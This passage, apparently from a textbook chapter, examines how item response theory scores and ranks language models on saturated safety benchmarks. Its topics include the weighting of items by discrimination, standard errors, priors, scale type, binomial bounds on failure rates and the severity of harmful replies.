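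The example also shows the logistic scale at work. Two extra failures on easy items lower the estimate by 0.35 when a model is at C's level. For a model with an ability near −3, which passes only about half of the easy items, the same two failures would lower it by less than 0.09. The same number of failures therefore moves the estimate about four times as far at the top. (The standard errors of the three estimates run from about 0.33 to 0.47, so they are larger than the gap of 0.25 between A and B.)

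### Why discrimination sets the weight and difficulty does not

The weighted sum follows directly from the 2PL formula. Let x be 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The probability of a model's whole record is the product of the probabilities of its answers, so the logarithm of that probability is a sum over the items:

log-likelihood = theta × Σ a·x − Σ a·b·x − Σ log(1 + exp(a(theta − b)))

The estimate of theta depends on how this expression changes with theta. The middle term contains the difficulties and the answers but not theta, so it shifts the whole curve up or down without moving the peak. The last term contains theta but no answers, so it is the same for every model that took the whole test. The answers therefore affect the position of the peak only through Σ a·x, the weighted sum in the table.

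Adding the standard normal prior contributes −theta²/2, which does not involve the answers either. At the peak the slope is zero, and this gives the condition used above:

Σ a·x = theta + Σ a·P

Here P is the probability of a pass on each item at that theta. The right-hand side rises with theta, so a larger weighted sum always means a higher estimate. Lacourly, San Martín and colleagues (2018), in *IRT scoring and the principle of consistent order*, prove that this holds for the mean and median of the posterior distribution as well as its peak. The result does not hold for models with a guessing parameter, where the weights change with ability, as *Microstate Response Model* (2026) shows.

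Difficulty drops out even though the estimate reacts to how surprising a failure is. Failing an easy item is more of a surprise, but passing it would have earned almost no credit. At a given theta, a pass pushes the estimate up by a(1 − P) and a failure pushes it down by a·P, so the difference between them is always a. At A's ability of 1.84, passing an easy item with a = 1 pushes the estimate up by 0.008, and failing it pushes the estimate down by 0.992. For a hard item with a = 2, the figures are 0.314 and 1.686.

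If all models answer the same questions, how much a correct answer contributes to estimated ability depends only on the question's discrimination, not its difficulty. Descriptions of IRT often get this wrong. *Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (2025), a study of medical benchmarks, states that correct answers to hard, highly discriminating questions contribute more to ability than correct answers to easy ones. Difficulty matters when models answer different questions, because the expected sum Σ a·P then covers different questions. This is also why Fonseca Rivera and colleagues can say that theta, unlike a raw pass rate, stays on a common scale when models take different subsets of a test.

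Theta closely tracks the weighted sum because of how it is calculated, so the close link is not evidence that theta measures something real. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example from a test of high-school politics. Model families differ visibly when their estimated abilities are plotted against the plain average of the models' probabilities for the correct answers. When the averages are weighted by discrimination, the points fall almost on a single curve. The paper warns that this results from the equation used to estimate ability and does not mean that the differences between families have disappeared.

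### Should A rank above B?

Many people would regard A as less safe than B, despite its higher ranking, if the easy items are blunt requests, such as for bomb instructions, and the hard ones are subtle or heavily disguised. In that case, A helped with the two most blatant requests, while B missed two that were harder to recognise as harmful.

Critics in education have made almost the opposite complaint. Lacourly and colleagues studied the answers of 63,498 students who took one version of Chile's 2016 university admission test in mathematics, which had 75 questions. They proposed a rule called the principle of consistent order. If one student answers at least as many questions correctly as another, and those questions are harder, the first student should get the higher score.

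The 2PL ranked 97.7 per cent of the students above at least one student who should have beaten them according to this rule. Some students with 20 correct answers ranked above students with 30. Lacourly and colleagues found similar results with an international test, so flaws in the Chilean test alone do not explain the problem. They trace it to the weighted sum, which gives the most weight to the questions that discriminate most, and those were often not the hardest.

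Under the principle of consistent order, A ranks above B because both passed 98 items and A passed the harder ones, whereas under the safety objection B ranks higher because it passed all the blunt ones. The 2PL follows neither rule, and it places A ahead in the invented test only because the hard items have the higher discrimination. If the easy items had a = 2 and the hard ones a = 1, with difficulties unchanged, B's theta would be 1.59 and A's 1.02.

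Supporters of the 2PL can reply that this is how it should be. *Stochastic Approximation EM for Exploratory Item Factor Analysis* (2019) describes an item's discrimination as the strength of its statistical relationship with the latent ability, which is the trait that the items share. If failures on the blunt items are only loosely related to the rest of a model's record, they may come from odd wording or a judge's mistake, and a ranking by the shared trait should give them less weight. If blunt requests separate the safer models from the others, the estimated discrimination of those items will be high and B will rank higher.

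Supporters can add that difficulty is a poor measure of how blatant a request is. A low b means only that models in this cohort usually pass the item. Developers may have trained their models heavily on one kind of severe request and neglected another, so a very dangerous request could have a high b.

They also reply that an evaluator can check for odd records separately. Person-fit statistics such as l_z compare a model's answers with the answers expected at its estimated ability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues note that a model which fails easy items while passing hard ones gets an improbable value even if its pass rate looks normal. According to *Careless responding detection revisited*, large negative values of l_z indicate misfit. In the worked example, however, A's l_z is only about −0.8, so this check would probably not flag A.

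The argument from discrimination is the better of the two replies, but it justifies only A's place in a ranking of models by the tendency that the items have in common. The objection is broader, because someone deciding whether to release A may care more about the two bomb requests than about that tendency.

The weights also create problems. As *Using Item Response Theory Models in Scaling Severity Scores in Alcohol Research* explains, moving from the Rasch model to the 2PL makes the results depend on the sample. A developer whose model fell below a rival with the same raw score would also have to be told that its model failed items which separated other models more sharply. Lacourly and colleagues consider this lack of transparency a serious drawback when much depends on the result.

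### Do the weights produce a better ranking?

The best experimental support for the view comes from capability tests. Hofmann and colleagues took between 61 and 94 saved versions, or checkpoints, from the training of each of six language models. They drew random questions from a benchmark and ranked the checkpoints once by raw score and once by ability, estimated with a 2PL fitted beforehand to the results of 102 other models. They then compared each checkpoint's rank with its rank on a second benchmark for the same capability. Both methods used random questions, so the experiment tests the ability estimate separately from any benefit of selecting questions. The table shows the average gap between a checkpoint's ranks on the two benchmarks, so lower numbers are better.

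| Questions drawn | Ranking by raw score | Ranking by ability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 |
| 50 | 15.2 | 11.1 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 |

The ability estimate did better at every test length, though only slightly with 500 questions. It predicted raw ranks on a different test, which is inherently harder than matching the ranks on the test it came from.

Hofmann and colleagues also tracked OLMo2-7B as it approached the ceiling on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. During the last 30 per cent of training, its raw score moved up and down without a clear trend, while its estimated ability kept rising. More training normally makes a model better at such tasks, so the ability estimate probably reflected progress that the raw score did not show. Their method also chose the questions in this comparison, so the difference was not due to the scale and the weights alone. With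 500 random questions, the average rank correlation between training time and the result was 0.79 for raw scores and 0.85 for ability estimates.

Safety researchers lack an equally good check. No series of models is known in advance to become steadily safer, and Spagliardi and colleagues consider it ill-posed to validate one safety benchmark against another, because the benchmarks cover different kinds of harm. They instead measured how well rankings from part of a test agreed with the raw scores on the full test. With random items from AIR-Bench, rankings by raw score and by ability did almost equally well. With 260 random items from Anthropic Red Team, raw scores did better, with a correlation of 0.96 compared with 0.91 for ability.

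That comparison favours the raw score, because the standard of success was also a raw score. If the 2PL correctly moved a model up five places, the move would count as an error. The study shows that theta spreads out the models at the top and mostly keeps their order, but it cannot show which ranking is right where the two disagree.

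## The view that a saturated test has little left to tell

Psychometrics also gives a reason not to read much into a latent ranking at the ceiling. A test-taker who passes nearly everything is clearly able, but the test cannot show how able. *Item-Weighted Likelihood Method for Measuring Growth in Longitudinal Study* points out that the true level could lie well beyond the range of the test. On this view, theta assigns different numbers to the top models but provides little reason to believe the differences, and a count of failures already shows any that are real.

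### Fisher information and the standard error

The precision of an ability estimate depends on the shape of the log-likelihood from the previous section. Its slope at a given theta is Σ a(x − P). P itself rises with theta at the rate aP(1 − P), so the slope falls at the rate

I(theta) = Σ a²P(1 − P)

This sum is the Fisher information of the test. If it is large, the log-likelihood has a sharp peak, and abilities slightly away from the peak explain the answers much less well. If it is close to zero, the curve is almost flat, and very different abilities explain the answers about equally well.

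The standard error follows from the same quantity. Suppose a model could take the test many times, with fresh randomness in its replies each time. At the model's true ability, the slope would vary around zero from one sitting to the next. A single pass-or-fail result has variance P(1 − P) and enters the slope with weight a, so the variance of the slope is again Σ a²P(1 − P), and its standard deviation is √I. Dividing this by I, the rate at which the slope falls, gives the typical shift in the estimate, √I / I = 1/√I. A standard normal prior adds 1 to the information, so the formula that Spagliardi and colleagues give for their MAP estimates is

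SE = 1/√(1 + Σ a²P(1 − P))

When P is close to 1, P(1 − P) is almost equal to 1 − P, the chance of a failure. For items with a discrimination of 1, the information in the whole test is therefore roughly the model's expected number of failures. Leaving the prior aside, a model with four expected failures has a standard error of about 0.5, and a model with one has a standard error of about 1. These figures are the same whether the test has 100 items or 10,000. Extra items improve the estimate only if the model has some chance of failing them.

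High discrimination does not help at this distance either. When ability is five units above difficulty, an item with a = 1 provides information of about 0.0066, and one with a = 2 provides only 0.00018, because the steeper curve flattens sooner.

The three models in the worked example took 90 easy items and 10 hard ones. Their standard errors come from these amounts of information:

| Model | Theta | From 90 easy items | From 10 hard items | From the prior | Standard error |
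|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.84 | 0.70 | 5.30 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| B | 1.59 | 0.90 | 7.19 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| C | 2.19 | 0.50 | 3.10 | 1.00 | 0.47 |

For each of the three models, the 90 easy items together contribute less to the ability estimate than the prior does. Model C has the best record but the least precise estimate. The estimates for A and B differ by 0.25, with a standard error of √(0.38² + 0.33²), or about 0.50. Under a normal approximation, the probability that A has the higher ability is about 69 per cent, so it is still unclear which of the two is better.

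Capability tests show the same loss of information. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Laplace-PSN-IRT*, fitted an IRT model with two extra item parameters to the answers of 12 language models on 29,309 items. At the 25th percentile of ability, 21 per cent of the items had almost no Fisher information (less than 0.0001), compared with 88 per cent at the ability of the strongest model. These figures treat the estimated difficulties as exact. When Mandujano Reyes averaged over the uncertainty in each difficulty, the share at the strongest model's ability fell to 6.5 per cent, because an item of uncertain difficulty may be hard enough to be informative. Part of the loss therefore comes from placing too much confidence in the item parameters.

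A test can also lose precision for the best models long before it saturates. Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026), in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, studied Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. The 29 models in their main analysis answered only 17 per cent of the questions correctly on average, yet test information peaked at an ability (theta) of −0.35, where most of the models scored, and fell above 0, where only the two or three strongest did.

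### Perfect scores

A perfect record puts no upper limit on ability, because the slope of the log-likelihood, Σ a(1 − P), is positive at every finite theta. The limit comes from the prior. With a standard normal prior, the estimate settles where theta equals Σ a(1 − P), the weighted number of failures expected at that ability, which for model C is 2.19. A model with that ability would pass all 100 items in about 25 per cent of sittings, while a model with an ability of 4 would do so in about 90 per cent. The answers alone fit the higher value much better, and C's estimate stays at 2.19 only because the prior gives an ability of 4 a very low probability.

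A different prior gives a different answer, as the table shows for a standard deviation of 2 and for no prior at all.

| Model | Failures | Prior with SD 1 | Prior with SD 2 | No prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 easy | 1.84 | 2.10 | 2.25 |
| B | 2 hard | 1.59 | 1.75 | 1.82 |
| C | none | 2.19 | 2.87 | infinite |

Raising the standard deviation of the prior from 1 to 2 leaves the order the same but more than doubles C's lead over A, from 0.35 to 0.77, even though the models' behaviour has not changed. The analyst's choice of prior therefore largely determines how far a model with a perfect score stands above the rest.

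Other scoring rules also yield finite values. *Regularized Bayesian calibration and scoring of the WD-FAB IRT model*, a study of a disability questionnaire, describes weighted likelihood estimation, which corrects most of the bias in maximum likelihood. For a perfect record on 100 copies of an item with a = 1 and b = −2, it gives a theta of 3.30, compared with 1.93 for MAP. The study also tests a prior that rules out extreme values by confining scores to a fixed interval around zero.

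Without such a rule, a test that adapts to the test-taker can itself go wrong. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) simulated 400 test-takers who each answered 20 items from a bank of 60. Unlike the 2PL, its model gives ability a lower and an upper limit. Maximum likelihood estimated some strong test-takers' ability at the upper limit, where every remaining item had zero information. The test then chose the next item practically at random, and the error for high performers tripled.

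No prior or scoring rule can separate two models that both passed everything on the same test. Their rows in the table are identical, so any IRT model gives them the same theta. To tell them apart, an evaluator needs information that isn't in the table, such as the text of the replies, which *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) uses. It calls an item saturated if the three strongest models from the previous half-year all answered it correctly. It then samples up to 100 such items in each domain and has the transcripts of correct answers judged. For safety tests, the equivalent would be to compare refusals, for instance by how much help each model gives before it declines.

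### Equal counts under the one-parameter model

The 1PL cannot separate two models with the same raw score on the same test. Its log-likelihood peaks at the theta where the expected weighted sum of passes equals the observed sum. Because all items have equal weight, the observed sum is the number of passes times a constant. The expected sum depends only on theta and the items, which are the same for both models. Two models that each pass 98 of 100 items therefore get the same estimate of theta.

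It may seem wasteful to ignore which items a model failed. Two items show why nothing is lost under the 1PL. Suppose that one has a difficulty of −3 and the other a difficulty of 1, both with a = 1, and that a model passes exactly one of them. The odds that it passed the easier one are

exp(theta + 3) / exp(theta − 1) = exp(4), or about 55 to 1

If a model passes exactly one of the two items, the probability that it passed the easier one does not depend on its ability, theta, which cancels out. We therefore learn nothing more about its ability by finding out which item it passed. The same argument works for any number of items.

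If the harder item instead has a discrimination of 2, the odds become exp(5 − theta), which is about 148 to 1 for a model with an ability of 0 and 20 to 1 for a model with an ability of 2. Theta no longer cancels, so the pattern adds information about ability beyond the count.

*Probability Time Trials* describes the main job in large state-wide school assessments as producing a table that converts raw scores to scale scores on the promised day. Once the item difficulties are known, the raw score alone is enough to find the scale score. A 1PL analysis of SimpleSafetyTests would likewise produce a table with 101 rows, one for each possible number of passes.

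Stanford AIMS Lab turns this result against the raw score as well. If ability and difficulty affect a response only through their difference, the number of passes contains everything relevant about ability only when the Rasch model holds. Anyone who reports a plain average as a measure of ability is therefore assuming the Rasch model, usually without having tested it. (Whether safety data favour the 1PL or the 2PL is a separate matter.)

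### The contrast between 0.957 and 0.999

Spagliardi and colleagues illustrate the extra resolution of theta with scores of 0.957 and 0.999 on Anthropic Red Team, or 43 failures and one. Raw scores already separate these two models very clearly. The difference is 0.042, and its standard error is

√(0.957 × 0.043/1,000 + 0.999 × 0.001/1,000) ≈ 0.0065

The two scores are therefore about 6.5 standard errors apart. If both models were equally likely to fail, a split of the 44 failures as uneven as 43 to 1 would occur less than once in a billion comparisons. The scores look similar only if one compares the successes (957 and 999) instead of the failures (43 and 1).

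A fairer test of the extra resolution would use two models with similar raw scores. The table compares the gap in log-odds with the strength of the evidence for several pairs of scores on a 1,000-item test.

| Raw scores | Failures | Gap in log-odds | Standard errors apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 and 0.750 | 500 and 250 | 1.10 | 12.0 |
| 0.957 and 0.999 | 43 and 1 | 3.80 | 6.5 |
| 0.990 and 0.997 | 10 and 3 | 1.21 | 1.9 |
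| 0.997 and 0.999 | 3 and 1 | 1.10 | 1.0 |

The first and last pairs have the same gap in log-odds. In the middle of the scale, where one model fails half of the items and the other fails a quarter, that gap comes from 250 extra failures. Near the top, where one model fails three items and the other fails one, it comes from two. Two equally safe models with four failures between them would split them 3 to 1 or more unevenly 62.5 per cent of the time.

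Supporters could correctly object that Fisher information depends on the scale. On the raw-score scale, the standard error shrinks near the top, from about 0.016 at a score of 0.5 to 0.001 at 0.999. But changing the scale stretches a gap and its standard error together. The gap between a model with 3 failures and one with 1 is 1.0 standard errors on the raw scale and 0.95 on the log-odds scale. The log-odds scale makes the gap easier to see on a graph, but the evidence for a difference is no stronger.

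Luck matters most when a test is used to pick the best model. Suppose ten equally safe models each have a 0.2 per cent chance of failing any item. On a 1,000-item test, there is about a 77 per cent chance that at least one of them gets a perfect score, and any model that did would top the ranking. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Design*, another chapter of the textbook, explains more generally that choosing the top-scoring model partly selects for luck.

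### What the units are

The "standard units" of theta on Anthropic Red Team cannot be standard deviations from the average of the 77 models tested. In those units, the models would have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. But 67 of them are at 1.19 or more, so the other ten would have to average about −8 or lower to bring the overall average to 0, and the standard deviation would then be at least 3.1.

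The priors probably explain why the abilities are so high. If most items have pass rates around 0.98, abilities have to exceed difficulties by about four units when a = 1. The fitting procedure can raise the abilities or lower the difficulties, and the standard normal priors penalise both by the square of their distance from zero. Since there are 1,000 difficulties and only 77 abilities, raising the abilities adds a much smaller penalty. The total penalty is smallest when the abilities rise by about 3.7 units and the difficulties fall by about 0.3. With only 77 items, each would move by two units. This rough calculation ignores discrimination, which the procedure can also adjust, but it shows that the zero point may depend partly on the length of the test.

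The unit can be chosen just as freely. *Expected a posteriori scoring in PROMIS®* explains how a widely used family of health questionnaires is scored by multiplying theta by 10 and adding 50. On that scale, the gap of nearly five units would be nearly fifty.

*The Bit Scale* goes further, pointing out that any transformation that preserves the order of the test-takers leaves the response probabilities unchanged, as long as the item curves change to match. The table applies this to the published range for the 67 models.

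| Scale | Lowest of the 67 models | Highest of the 67 models |
|---|---|---|
| Theta | 1.19 | 6.06 |
| 10 × theta + 50 | 61.9 | 110.6 |
| exp(theta) | 3.3 | 428 |
| 1/(1 + exp(−theta)) | 0.77 | 0.998 |

All four versions predict every response equally well, including the one in the last row, where the models are again bunched up under a ceiling of 1. The responses therefore cannot show that theta is the right scale and the bunched-up one is wrong. Preferring theta requires an argument from outside the data, and psychometricians disagree about whether there is a good one.

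### The dispute over equal intervals

On an interval scale, a difference of a given size means the same thing anywhere on the scale, as a difference of ten degrees Celsius does on a thermometer. An ordinal scale gives only the order. Saying that two models differ by five units of theta, their latent ability, tells us more than which one ranks higher only if theta is an interval scale.

Practical guides often treat the matter as settled. *Measuring what matters in healthcare*, for example, states that the latent variable in IRT has an interval scale, while the older total-score approach gives an ordinal one.

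Followers of Rasch defend a narrower claim. *Promoting the Rasch Model* argues that a unique S-shaped transformation turns the raw score into an interval measure when responses fit the one-parameter model, and that the raw score's scale level is undefined when they do not. This argument does not support the two-parameter (2PL) model, which both safety studies use.

The usual justification comes from additive conjoint measurement, a theory that Luce and Tukey published in 1964. Length has a unit because people can lay rods end to end, but nobody can combine two abilities that way. Stanford AIMS Lab explains that the probabilities of different models passing different items can be used instead. If these probabilities meet certain conditions, researchers can give each model and each item a number so that the chance of a pass depends only on the difference between the two. These numbers form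 an interval scale.

One condition is that the models have the same order on every item. Another, called double cancellation, requires the spacing between models to be consistent from item to item. The Rasch model satisfies both. The 2PL satisfies the first but violates the second because each item converts theta into log-odds at its own rate. Defenders of the 2PL reply that its scale is good enough for ranking models and choosing items, and that discarding items until the rest discriminate equally would lose information.

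Some critics consider even the Rasch argument too generous. According to *Measurement Theory*, a set of lecture notes on psychology, Michell and Kyngdon hold that standard psychometric practice may be unable to show that a psychological attribute is a quantity at all. *What are we really measuring?* takes up this challenge, arguing that IRT treats the latent trait as continuous from the outset and so presupposes the structure that still needs to be established. On the other side, the lecture notes cite Borsboom, Mellenbergh and Zand Scholten, who think IRT already offers useful tools for measurement. Sijtsma observes that accepting the critics' position would require major changes in psychology and could slow research considerably.

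Other papers question the terms of the debate. *On Measurement Scales* (2022) finds the division into ordinal and interval scales too coarse, which would allow for scales that give some information about distances without exactly equal units. *Scale Type Revisited* (2023) denies that scale type is essential to developing a measure, and notes that researchers mean different things by "interval".

Language models could help settle part of the dispute. Psychologists cannot estimate how likely a person is to pass an item by asking it repeatedly, because people remember questions they have already answered. Stanford AIMS Lab points out that an evaluator can do this with a language model by sampling many replies to one prompt. The evaluator can then check the conditions directly. If they fail, the models and items tested do not share a common interval scale, though the ranking might still hold.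 A successful check would show that the responses reflect some quantity, though not necessarily safety.

The check is hardest when a model passes almost every time. To estimate the log-odds for one model on one item with a standard error of 0.5, an evaluator needs about 16 replies if the chance of a pass is 0.5, but about 4,000 if it is 0.999. The existing data do not allow the check anyway, because Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected only one reply per model and item, at a temperature of zero, a setting that removes most of the randomness from the replies.

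The dispute hardly affects the ranking, because all but the most sceptical accept that theta can order the models if the 2PL fits. It does affect the claim about five units, because under the 2PL that number is a distance on a scale the analyst has chosen, and other scales fit the responses equally well.

### Comparing models that took different items

The strongest reply to these criticisms is that latent ability estimates can compare AI models that answered different questions. The meaning of a raw score changes with the items, but theta can stay on one scale if the item parameters are known. In the Rasch model, an item's difficulty cancels out of the odds ratio between two AI models, so the comparison does not depend on which item they answered. The 2PL lacks this property, but it can still correct for the items each AI model received.

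Suppose one model passes 98 of 100 easy items (a = 1, b = −2) and another passes 60 of 100 hard ones (a = 1, b = 3). Without a prior, each model's estimated ability, theta, is the log-odds of its score plus the difficulty of its items. This gives 3.89 − 2 = 1.89 for the first model and 0.41 + 3 = 3.41 for the second, so the second is probably better despite its much lower raw score.

The standard errors in this example are 0.71 and 0.20, so the gap of 1.5 is about twice its standard error. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the easy test. A common scale makes the comparison possible, but it cannot make the first model's estimate more precise. The result also depends on knowing the difficulty of both sets of items on the same scale, which is hard to establish if no model has answered both.

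This advantage would matter if evaluators gave different models different items, as they do in adaptive testing, or replaced old items with new ones. It does not apply to the ranking of the 77 models on Anthropic Red Team, because all of them answered the same 1,000 items.

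## The view that failure rates and severity matter more than rank

The first two views differ on how well a saturated test can rank the best models. A third view is that rank matters little. Anyone deciding whether to release a model needs to know how often it will fail and how much harm those failures will do. Its rank among the 77 models is not enough to tell them this, because even the first may fail too often and even the last may be safe enough.

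### Tests that rank and tests that check a standard

Educational testing separates norm-referenced tests, which compare test-takers with each other, from criterion-referenced tests, which check what each test-taker can do. A university with 200 places for 1,000 applicants needs an exam that separates stronger applicants from weaker ones, so an exam that everyone passes is useless. A driving test checks whether each learner can drive safely, so nothing is wrong with the test if everyone passes because they all can.

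*Criterion-Referenced Tests* (1972), a conference paper, points out that published definitions vary so much that the same test can be norm-referenced under one and criterion-referenced under another. Safety benchmarks can also be either, since a leaderboard may rank models on the same prompts that a developer uses to check a model before release.

The purpose of an evaluation affects which items are worth keeping. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues drop items that every model passes because they want to rank models. An evaluator checking whether models meet a standard would keep such an item, for instance a request to explain how to build a bomb, because it would be alarming if a new model failed it.

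Some writers on testing went further and argued that scores on a criterion-referenced test need not vary at all. Woodson rejects this view in *The Issue of Item and Test Variance for Criterion-Referenced Tests* because it judges a test by the scores of one sample. His objection applies well to safety tests, because a model without safety training can still fail an item that all current models pass.

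Vidgen, Scherrer and colleagues (2023) designed SimpleSafetyTests as a quick first check for severe weaknesses, so they chose 100 requests that almost any application should refuse. The test found many such weaknesses in 2023. Without a system prompt, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 (13B) gave no unsafe replies, but Dolly v2, another open model, gave unsafe replies to 69 per cent of the prompts. If nearly every new model now passes, that is good news about how models handle blunt requests, and the test has still served its purpose. Vidgen and colleagues warn that a clean result does not guarantee that a model has no risks.

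A standard also needs a pass mark, and designers set very different ones. In *InvisibleBench* (2025), a test for AI systems that support caregivers, a single critical failure reduces the score to zero. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) flags a system as unsuitable for deployment if at least 20 per cent of its actions are unsafe. A system with three unsafe results in 100 would be well below the 20 per cent threshold but could still score zero under the *InvisibleBench* rule.

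### What a count of failures supports

A count of failures supports a statement about one model that involves no other models. Suppose a model passes all n prompts in a test, and the prompts are independent. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 0.05:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

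Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If a model has no failures in 100 trials, the length of SimpleSafetyTests, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 3 per cent. The bound falls to 0.75 per cent for the 400 trials of HarmBench and 0.3 per cent for the 1,000 trials of Anthropic Red Team.

If there are some failures, the exact binomial interval gives a lower and an upper limit for the failure rate. If the true rate were at the lower limit, there would be a 2.5 per cent chance of seeing at least as many failures as were observed, and at the upper limit there would be the same chance of seeing that many or fewer. *PresenceBench* (2026) reports 13 safety failures in 360 cases, or 3.61 per cent, with an exact binomial interval from 1.94 to 6.10 per cent.

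AI developers rarely report this much. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, made a preliminary review of nine public documents and found only one result that came with both an exact number of failures and an exact number of trials. (Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, the research arm of a security vendor.)

Kaur's calculations also show why a test can be long enough to check whether a model meets a standard but too short to rank models. AdvBench has 520 prompts. A model that really failed 1 per cent of such prompts would pass all of them 0.5 per cent of the time, so passing all of them is strong evidence that a model's failure rate is below 1 per cent. But if one model fails 1 per cent and another fails half as often, a comparison on 520 prompts has a 22.6 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Raising that chance to 80 per cent takes about 3,679 prompts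 per model.

A test of 520 prompts is too small to measure very low failure rates reliably. A model with a failure rate of 0.1 per cent would pass all 520 prompts 59.4 per cent of the time.

All these figures assume that prompts are independent, but benchmark designers often write them in families that share a template or theme. Suppose that 1,000 prompts come in families of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 between results in the same family. If an AI model passes them all, the beta-binomial model that Kaur recommends for such cases gives an upper bound on its failure rate of about 0.6 per cent instead of 0.3.

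The wording of test questions adds another uncertainty. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, reworded the questions in eight language and reasoning tasks and gave them to seven small open models. In the worst case, the score on the original wording differed from the score across rewordings by 15 percentage points. These were not safety tests, and the scores of a larger model that refuses blunt requests may well vary less with wording. But a binomial interval does not cover this kind of error.

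### From failures per thousand to failures in use

Small differences between failure rates add up over many requests. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies a failure rate by the expected number of queries to estimate how many failures will occur in use. The table applies the same calculation to ten million requests similar to those in the test.

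| Failures in 1,000 | 95% interval for the rate | Expected failures in ten million | Range implied by the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | up to 0.30% (one-sided) | 0 | up to 30,000 |
| 1 | 0.003% to 0.56% | 10,000 | 250 to 56,000 |
| 3 | 0.06% to 0.87% | 30,000 | 6,200 to 87,000 |

A difference of 20,000 failures would matter a great deal to the people affected. But the ranges overlap widely, and even a model that passed every test could produce 30,000 failures.

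The words "similar to those in the test" also matter, because test prompts are not a random sample of what people ask. Vidgen and colleagues wrote their own prompts and say that real users may not often write such prompts. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 queries from a public collection of real chats. The benchmark prompts had a textual similarity of about 0.18 with each other and less than 0.06 with the real queries. They might still resemble real attacks. Most of those chats were ordinary use, and no large public collection of attacks exists for comparison.

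Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the failure rate for each type of harm by how common such requests are in real chats. Claude 3 Haiku, their example, failed 2.2 per cent of AIR-Bench's self-harm requests and 4.9 per cent of those about hate or toxicity. In a large collection of real chats, about 5 queries in 10,000 concerned self-harm and 14 in 10,000 concerned hate or toxicity. This gives an estimated 11 failures per million queries for self-harm and 69 for hate or toxicity, a roughly sixfold difference, compared with a twofold difference in failure rates on the test.

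A model's estimated harm can depend more on how many people use it than on how it behaves. Yu and colleagues built a small trial benchmark on mental-health conversations with American teenagers. In scenarios involving suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate replies 12.5 per cent of the time. The estimated burden of potential harm was still about 14 times as high for GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because the estimate assigns 59 per cent of the teenagers to its platform and 3 per cent to Claude's. This could help a health authority set priorities, but it gives a school no reason to prefer either model, because the same pupils would use whichever one the school chose.

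A failure rate per reply understates the risk from people who keep asking for a harmful answer. If each attempt independently has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 392 attempts succeeds is 98 per cent. At 0.1 per cent per attempt, it is still 32 per cent.

### Severity

One failure on a request for help with a weapon may do more harm than many rude replies. Neither the raw score nor a 2PL weight reflects this difference in severity.

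Suppose model D fails three mild items out of 1,000 and model E fails only one, a weapons item. E has the higher raw score, but if the weapons failure is more than three times as bad as a mild one, E's failure is worse than D's three combined. An evaluator can conclude this without knowing whether the weapons failure is ten or a thousand times as bad.

Most safety benchmarks do not record how severe a failure is. Yu and colleagues found that 79 per cent of safety benchmarks rely on pass rates, and that only 36 out of 210 distinguish levels of severity. Only 14 of those 36 justify the levels by earlier research, industry standards or usage policies. The others rely on the designers' judgement or a language model's labels, or give no reason. Even a well-justified order of levels does not show whether the step from level 1 to level 2 is as large as the step from level 4 to level 5.

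Some studies collect graded ratings but reduce them to pass or fail. In *ReSI* (2026) and *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o rates each reply from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, but only a 5 counts as a failure. Spagliardi and colleagues count every reply below the safest category as a failure. A reply with some harmful detail would therefore pass in the first two studies and fail in the third.

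A binary success rate can hide serious cases. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) tested a defence for AI agents that reduced the binary rate of successful attacks to zero, but one episode was still serious on a severity scale.

OpenAI has measured severity separately from frequency. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method that penalises a reply according to how harmful it is, instead of teaching the model only when to refuse. The paper compares GPT-5 Thinking, which had this training, with the older o3 on 620 prompts related to biological risks. Of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe replies, 14.7 per cent were of moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7 per cent of o3's. GPT-5 Thinking also gave fewer unsafe replies, so a pass rate would show an improvement but not the reduction in severity.

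Failure rate and severity can also move in opposite directions. In a controlled experiment with two otherwise matched models, the new training slightly increased failures on malicious requests about illegal activity, but Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were probably mild. A pass rate alone would make the new training look worse on these requests. However, another language model rated the severity, and OpenAI was testing its own method.

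Severity also affects how long a test should be. Kaur considers a regulator who thinks that releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. The regulator initially thinks it equally likely that the model fails at a given rate or at half that rate. To justify release, a test with no failures has to shift the odds to 100 to 1 in favour of the lower rate. This takes 915 prompts if the higher rate is 1 per cent, 9,204 if it is 0.1 per cent and 92,097 if it is 0.01 per cent. The worst harms may well be among the rarest, and passing an ordinary benchmark is weak evidence that a model avoids them.

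### When failure rates can be compared

Reporting failure rates instead of ranks does not make the rates comparable. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examine attack success rates, the share of harmful goals for which an attack gets the model to comply. They set two conditions for a meaningful comparison. The underlying quantities must be alike (conceptual coherence), and the tests must measure them accurately (measurement validity).

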